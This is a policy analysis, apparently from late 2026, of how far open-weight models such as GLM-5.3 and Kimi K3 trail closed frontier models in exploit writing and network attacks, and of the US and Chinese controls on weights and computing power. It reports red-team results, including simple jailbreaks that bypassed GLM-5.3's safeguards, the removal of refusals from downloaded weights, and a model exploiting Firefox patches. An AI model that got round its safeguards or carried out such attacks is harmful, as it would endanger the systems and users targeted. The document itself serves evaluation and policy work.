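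Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the House committee, asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June letter therefore gave the voluntary review some force, even though no court had confirmed that the letter was lawful. A company planning a launch might well accept a few weeks' delay to avoid a sudden shutdown. The threat works only if the developer can still withdraw the model, so it would not have worked for an open-weight model such as Inkling, whose weights cannot be recalled after release.

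## How far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability

The four House members who asked Lutnick about comparable models in June 2026 raised the problem of foreign availability. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states as policy that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources. Part 768 of the EAR sets out how BIS decides whether a comparable foreign item exists. For model weights, most of the evidence comes from tests that governments, companies and researchers ran between July and October 2026, mainly on Chinese models.

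### Comparable foreign items in US law

Part 768 sets four conditions. The item must come from a source outside US jurisdiction, the country in question must actually be able to obtain it, it must be comparable in quality to the controlled item, and there must be enough of it to make the US control ineffective. Exporters can ask BIS for an assessment, and BIS can start one itself. If all four conditions hold, BIS normally lifts the control or grants the licence. The President may keep the control on national security grounds, and the government then tries to persuade the supplying countries to restrict the item too.

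Officials wrote these rules with physical goods in mind, and published weights easily meet some of the conditions. BIS has to work out whether foreign factories could make enough machine tools, but one published copy of a model's weights is enough because anyone can copy it. Weights are also easy to obtain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.AI released the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. At one byte per weight, the file is 320 gigabytes. Under the condition about the source, however, OpenAI's gpt-oss would not count as foreign, although a foreign ministry can download it as easily as a Chinese model.

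The remaining criterion is comparable quality, for which the regulation lists function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to limit hacking, BIS should compare models' hacking ability. ECCN 4E091 instead used an aggregate of general benchmarks.

Part 768 applies only to items that BIS controls for national security reasons. BIS could avoid the procedure by citing another reason for the control, such as regional stability, but that would not solve the practical problem.

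### How testers turn scores into months

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most direct estimate of the gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

To estimate how far an open-weight model trails the frontier, testers give it a set of tasks, find a leading closed model that did about equally well, and count the months between the two release dates. AISI did this with two kinds of task.

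The first was a set of 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, and 19 for someone with three to ten years. The other eight needed an expert. Each model had five attempts per exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI compared the models' average success rates.

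The second was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and compared the average number of steps completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
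| GLM-5.2 | Short exercises | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short exercises | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not a leading cyber model even then, so V4-Pro must trail the frontier by more than seven months on this test. The figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, better than it fits open models in general. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than exercises, and because a model may get stuck because of poor planning as well as poor hacking.

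CAISI used a different method and got the same answer for GLM-5.2. It combines results from many tests into one scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For a difference of *d* points:

odds for the stronger model ÷ odds for the weaker model = 10^(*d*/400)

If the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, so it solves the task about 9 per cent of the time. The lag is how long ago leading US models were at the open model's level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber ability. Its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, so it trailed by less in cyber ability than in general ability.

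An open-weight model can trail the frontier by only a few months and still be much less capable. Both institutes matched GLM-5.2 to models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The measured lag does not reflect such a jump until an open-weight model matches it or clearly fails to, and AISI warned that its result could not predict how long catching up would take.

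### Partial exploits and complete ones

The first indication of the gap came from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights were public and found it far behind the frontier. Their main measure was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program, through reading and changing memory, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

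Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. The score understates the gap because it gives credit for unfinished exploits. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. An unskilled person could not use a half-finished exploit, though a skilled one might be able to complete it.

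Just two months earlier, complete exploits were rare even among closed models. In the benchmark results Anthropic described in May, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model achieved it, on two flaws and only with its developer's scaffolding, and no others did.

Z.AI narrowed the gap in August with GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments specifically to find vulnerabilities. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of these abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI's own measurements, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, put GLM-5.3 at 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 at 83.8 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was well behind, with 54.4 per cent against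 78.0.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.AI |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.AI |

The testers used different set-ups, so small differences in this table mean little. GLM-5.3 still appears to have passed GPT-5.5 and come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly in April.

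Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts and the attempts were independent, the difference of six could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, an open model matched Mythos Preview in four to five months, at the short end of AISI's range.

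Two government bodies also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. In an assessment of 17 September quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The ExploitBench scores from CAISI and Z.AI show about the same increase.

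In September, an exporter asking BIS for an assessment under part 768 would therefore have had a good case if the controlled item had been Mythos Preview, but a poor one if it had been Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 clearly trailed Mythos 5 in Z.AI's timed test, completing 105 exploit tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 also gained less from the extra four hours, completing 25 more tasks compared with 66 for Mythos 5.

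### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit is only one part of an intrusion, and "The Last Ones" tests a full 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had earlier reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

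One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparing models. The single success still matters for security. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who tried ten such networks would have a 65 per cent chance of taking over at least one.

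Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a line of attack, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three scenarios at least once. In those three, it moved from a compromised application to internal services, controlled several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract data. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

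Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. That gap is longer than the four to five months suggested by the exploit tests. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. Open models seem to trail further in long, connected attacks than in individual hacking skills.

### What safeguards do to the comparison

Attackers also need a model that will comply with their requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits for the British and American testers. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in a CAISI test, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without malicious framing.

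Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and was comparing a competitor's product with its own, so the exact percentages warrant some caution, but the other tests support the general finding. The figures matter mainly for hosted use of GLM-5.3, since people who download the model can remove its refusals.

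Safeguards also affect the practical gap between open and closed models. CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure their full ability. The measured lag therefore compares open models with versions of closed models that most attackers can't get. For a criminal who has no vetted account and can't find a reliable jailbreak, GLM-5.3 may have been more useful than Mythos 5 as soon as its weights appeared.

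### From benchmarks to Firefox

Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. "The Last Ones", a simulated network, has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure a path through it existed. An experiment on the Firefox browser avoided part of this problem because Firefox is real software that some 200 million people use.

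Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive them in an update. This interval, called the patch gap, gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information available when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. For every version, the model built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, with no action by the visitor beyond loading the page.

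When attacking the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 also had to use a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, with the fastest taking 12 hours. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A criminal could avoid much of that research expense. The first group to try something similar would still have to experiment, but repeating the attack on a new version would then be cheap.

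The team spent a similar amount attacking Chrome and failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The failure does show that results against one product don't carry over to another, even when both are web browsers.

There was less evidence of real attacks. According to Blanco, AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

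### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. In late 2025 CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss. The Chinese model led on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench, by 50.5 per cent to 42.2, but trailed on another, Cybench, by 40.0 to 49.5. According to *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 in a private test in spring 2026, though Z.AI had allegedly trained it on Opus 4.6's outputs. The models had to find and exploit flaws that the testers had previously discovered themselves, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank.

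The same model can score differently on the same benchmark. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Later that month, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent. The difference does not change the ranking, but it is about a quarter of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

A low token limit cuts off a model that works slowly but would eventually succeed. AISI checked for this by repeating its short exercises with 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. Token limits also don't account for price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times. The extra runs would help if the model had failed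 through bad luck, but not if it lacked a skill that one of the steps required.

The testers also made limited efforts to draw out the open models' full capabilities. AISI did no special tuning and thinks it slightly underestimated them. None of the government tests included the adversarial fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 restricted the choice of tests, so the model's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. These limits probably made the lag look longer than it was.

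Some tests overstate how well both open-weight and closed models find new flaws, because the models can remember the original code. In one such test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code to notice what had changed. Attackers looking for an unknown flaw have no clean version of the code to compare it with. Closed models also relied on memory, so the effect on open-weight models' measured lag is unclear.

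Tests on undefended targets may overstate how close open models would be to the frontier in a real attack, because the weaker model's failed attempts only use up time and tokens.

Several of the testers had a stake in the results. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong cyber skills three days after GLM-5.3's announcement. Z.AI wanted to advertise a capable model. CAISI belongs to the department that runs US export controls. But the testers' main findings agree even though their interests don't all favor the same result. Anthropic and Z.AI both put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview in writing exploits, and Z.AI published the figures on which its own model scored far below Mythos 5.

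### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes an unusually frank account of how Moonshot measured and then lowered the model's ability to write working exploits. The model seems to use the same base as Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning.

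The reduction may not have put K3.1 Pro behind GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues took Moonshot's early benchmark results to suggest that K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox. It is also uncertain how long the reduction would last once others had the weights, since they could train the model on hacking exercises.

In assessing foreign availability, BIS might find K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot published it, clearly weaker than a controlled American model. But if a few weeks of further training restored what Moonshot had removed, attackers would already have a closer substitute than the published scores suggested.

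## American and Chinese measures on open weights and computing power, July to November 2026

By September 2026 anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.3, but officials could still influence who used such models and how quickly developers trained the next ones. The US government focused mainly on customers and computing power. The Chinese government drafted an export control on AI technology, but the draft made open publication one of the easiest ways to export such technology.

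### Sanctions and bans on use

In July 2026 US officials threatened to sanction Chinese developers and add them to the Entity List over the distillation of American models. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list with items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies over the theft of trade secrets, according to an Associated Press report republished as *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had founded one of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Another had given it seed money, and the other three had links to that investor. A jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, though a judge later dismissed the espionage charges. The case did not involve model outputs.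 A month after the sanctions, two House committees recommended that the government penalise "illicit extraction", so they evidently thought it had not done enough about distillation.

An Entity List entry would have done little to restrict open weights. It limits what a company can buy from others, but the company can still publish its own work. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3.

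The Department of Homeland Security instead restricted the government's use of DeepSeek. In an order dated 24 July and published in the Federal Register on 20 October, it told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order does not cover national security systems, and agencies may ask for exceptions.

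*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department gave as its reasons that data goes to servers in China, that the products might carry malware, and that they put federal systems at risk. The first reason applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, but an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines need not send DeepSeek any data. The order may protect federal networks from an untrusted supplier, but it does not stop attackers from using the model.

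China's commerce ministry called the ban an abuse of administrative power to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### The House report of 20 November

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also drew on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued in September.

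The companies used Chinese models mostly for commercial reasons. The models were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and the committees found no American open-weight model that competed on both price and performance. They also found the use hard to trace, because a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

The committees wrote that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. GLM-5.3's test results support this for writing exploits, but less clearly for attacking whole networks.

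The report also describes a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to press accounts that the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool from China running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are more serious evidence than any benchmark, though they don't show that the attacker needed that particular model. They also don't contradict Lambert's remark that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, because the reported model was a different one.

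The committees sorted their recommendations under five aims:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models are running in the United States
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set durable rules and work with allies

Threat information and defences take up about five of the twelve pages. That emphasis makes sense because better defences help against any model, wherever it comes from and however many copies exist. The first aim is harder to reconcile with the committees' concern about cyberattacks. To win over the companies they questioned, an American alternative would probably have to be open-weight too, and attackers could then download it as easily as the Chinese models.

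Much of the report is about dependence on Chinese models. The committees compare them to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They worry that Chinese developers will raise their prices or that Beijing will cut off access. These are fair concerns about future versions, but a company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it.

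US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, but it had not become law by early December.

### Licences for computing power abroad

For years, US rules kept the best American AI chips from Chinese buyers, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, because BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing had left such rentals outside the EAR. The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that gap. It also formally ended the Diffusion Rule.

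The rule controls chips according to what the data centre will do with them, rather than declaring remote access to be an export. This gives BIS a stronger legal basis than it had in June, when its letter to Anthropic treated the use of a hosted model as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as narrowing the earlier advice without fully overturning it.

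Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. A supplier or data centre can work through them like this:

1. **The item.** The rule covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.
2. **The customer.** It applies if the data centre will provide computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre's own location makes no difference.
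3. **The amount.** The computing power must exceed 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres that are networked to work as one count together.
4. **Knowledge.** The supplier must know of this use at the time of the transaction. BIS expects suppliers to investigate who owns their customers.
5. **The use.** Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network, are exempt.
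6. **The decision.** If no exemption applies, the supplier needs a licence, and BIS judges each application case by case.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Johor starts with local customers and later signs a large Chinese one, the party making that change needs a licence, even though no chips have moved. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

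The threshold is low by the standards of current training. Processing performance is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers, the limit therefore equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is a reasonable assumption for training, the time needed would be:

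training time = operations ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17)

A Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power at one site, without a licence, to repeat the main training of Kimi K2, a strong open model from 2025. That training, about 3 × 10^24 operations, would take almost four months, while a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. Renting just under the limit at several sites would not help much with a larger run, because connecting the sites to train one model would probably make them count as one site. Separate sites would still be useful for experiments and for serving customers.

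The rule also addresses physical diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

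BIS lists cyber operations among several reasons for the restriction. It says Chinese and other companies could use rented computing power to train and run models that support "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", along with weapons development and disinformation. The notice gives no estimate of how much hacking ability the restriction would prevent. The notice uses "super intelligence", or SI, where other rules use "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order requires the term, but this does not limit the rule to machines smarter than people.

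According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

### Early signs of delay

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI, could face delays to new models, according to unnamed people close to the companies. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but thought the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and the release might slip into 2027.

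The new rule cannot explain Z.AI's first delay, which came before BIS acted. One of the sources blamed that delay partly on the safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic use to try to prevent distillation, so private controls on hosted access had already slowed a Chinese model. On 23 November Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If that is true, a shortage of chips may delay the largest models more than smaller ones that are still useful.

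These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule does not impose. But The Business Times also carried a report that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, so their owners seem to expect the rule to reduce that demand.

### Why Beijing allowed the releases

The Chinese government could have stopped the releases, but President Xi Jinping seemed to rule that out on 17 July, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue whatever the risk.

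Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, rejects that reading. The second of Xi's four principles called for risk awareness, security and controllability, and he closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source and openness dates back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

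He then asks why the government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 when it plainly could have prevented it. He starts with the benefits. Open models showed that China was closer to the frontier than outsiders had thought, put Chinese technology into companies' work around the world, and helped start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit a country short of chips, because other people can supply the hardware to run a published model. And they undercut the prices of the American companies that US chip controls are meant to help.

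Webster also considers two dangers that might change officials' minds. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He takes cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously and thinks they could one day change officials' position, but he sees no sign that they have. He cites the British and American tests that put recent Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive hacking.

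That evidence was soon out of date. Webster's article appeared on 17 August, while Z.AI was still withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Chinese officials had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes similar talks about training data and chip designs.

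### The draft of 16 October

China controls exports of know-how through a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026).

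Two of the draft's AI entries deal directly with hacking. One would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could harm everyone's security if non-state groups obtained it. BIS gave a similar reason for controlling weights in January 2025.

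For models in general, the draft uses thresholds. A magazine article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that it would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The first condition uses the American threshold. By the estimates given earlier, the strongest Chinese open models of 2025 fell far below it, so the draft may cover models mainly through the other two conditions. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking in September, has only 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the limit. The draft would cover it on general ability only if it ranked in the top ten, so the separate entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities are important.

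China's draft rules would also prohibit exports of large-model technology trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

What counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology leaves China:

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
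|---|---|
| Through an API, a website or an app | Not an export of the model's technology |
| As a light version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | An export that normally needs a licence |
| Through publication of the weights | An export with an automatic licence |
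| By download of weights already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said that companies would get the automatic licence almost immediately after declaring the export. The ministry would therefore learn of a release and could object to it, but would not normally delay it.

It is hard to tell from the draft whether the hacking entries would treat a general-purpose model that writes malware very well as malicious-code technology, or would cover only tools built for that purpose. Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software has the same ambiguity. The answer matters more in China, because an automatic licence would make little sense for a technology that nobody may export.

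Temporary rules took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of its owner to foreigners. The ministry can add cases by notice. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. That was six days after the rules took effect, so registration does not seem to have been much of an obstacle.

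The requirement on changes of control suggests a motive other than preventing misuse. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. A developer gives away less of its private methods and future earnings by publishing its weights than by selling itself to a foreign company, which may help explain why the draft is less strict about publication than about a sale.

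Public comments closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December, so the registration requirement was still in force and the thresholds were still proposals.

### Who could stop the next open release

The American and Chinese measures cover different things and leave different gaps:

| Measure | Object | Main stated reasons | Power over an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
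| US order on DeepSeek | Use by federal civilian agencies | Data security, malware | None |
| US rule of 19 November | Chips and rented computing power | Military, intelligence and cyber uses | Can delay training, but not block publication |
| Chinese draft of 16 October | Transfer of technology, including unpublished weights | Misuse, national security | Could block publication if officials withheld the licence |

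Both governments mentioned cyberattacks, but neither placed a firm restriction on publishing weights. The American rule is meant to delay or weaken the next Chinese model. Once Z.AI has trained GLM-5.5, whatever chips it used, BIS cannot use the rule to keep the weights off the internet. The rule does not restrict American open models either, since a US developer needs no licence to publish weights or to rent chips for its own work.

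China's government is better placed to stop a Chinese release. It has power over the developers and their staff, and the draft would give it advance notice. The ministry could remove open publication from the list of cases that qualify for automatic licences, or rule that a particular model contains prohibited malicious-code technology. Webster observes that it could also act informally.

So far it has chosen not to, and the benefits he lists remain. The November rule may strengthen one of them, because a developer with fewer chips has more reason to let others run its models. A serious attack on Chinese banks or power companies by someone using a Chinese open model would be a stronger reason to reconsider than anything the United States has done to the developers.

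## What a delay in the spread of weights is worth

BIS wrote its 2025 weights control to delay the spread of dangerous abilities rather than prevent it. The control's value therefore depends on how many months it adds and what defenders do in that time. It probably adds far less time than the gap between closed and open models, because developers already keep their best weights private.

### What a weights control changes

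Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their best models on servers in the United States. A licence requirement for weights does not affect customers who only use the models on those servers.

Export controls on weights do matter in a few other situations. A developer may want to store its weights in a foreign data centre, close to customers there. A foreign cloud company may want to buy a copy and host the model itself, or a ministry may want one on its own machines. An American cloud company may train a model for a foreign-owned customer and hand over the result. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that BIS told such companies to treat this as a warning sign.

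An export control can block an extra copy of the weights or require its holder to protect it. Suppose thieves have a 3 per cent chance each year of breaking into any one site that stores the weights. With ten equally secure and independent sites, the yearly chance that they break into at least one is about 26 per cent, so a control that kept the developer to a single site would prevent most of the risk. But blocking foreign copies achieves much less if the developer's own American data centre is the easiest target.

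### Theft

The US research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, hidden devices and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, mostly against other kinds of target. A thief who gets the weights then needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of calculations that the weights fit into. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

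RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security standards, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing security level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since companies do not publish the information. If it is still roughly right, a determined intelligence service could steal the weights from a developer's own data centre in the United States, and export law would not delay the theft.

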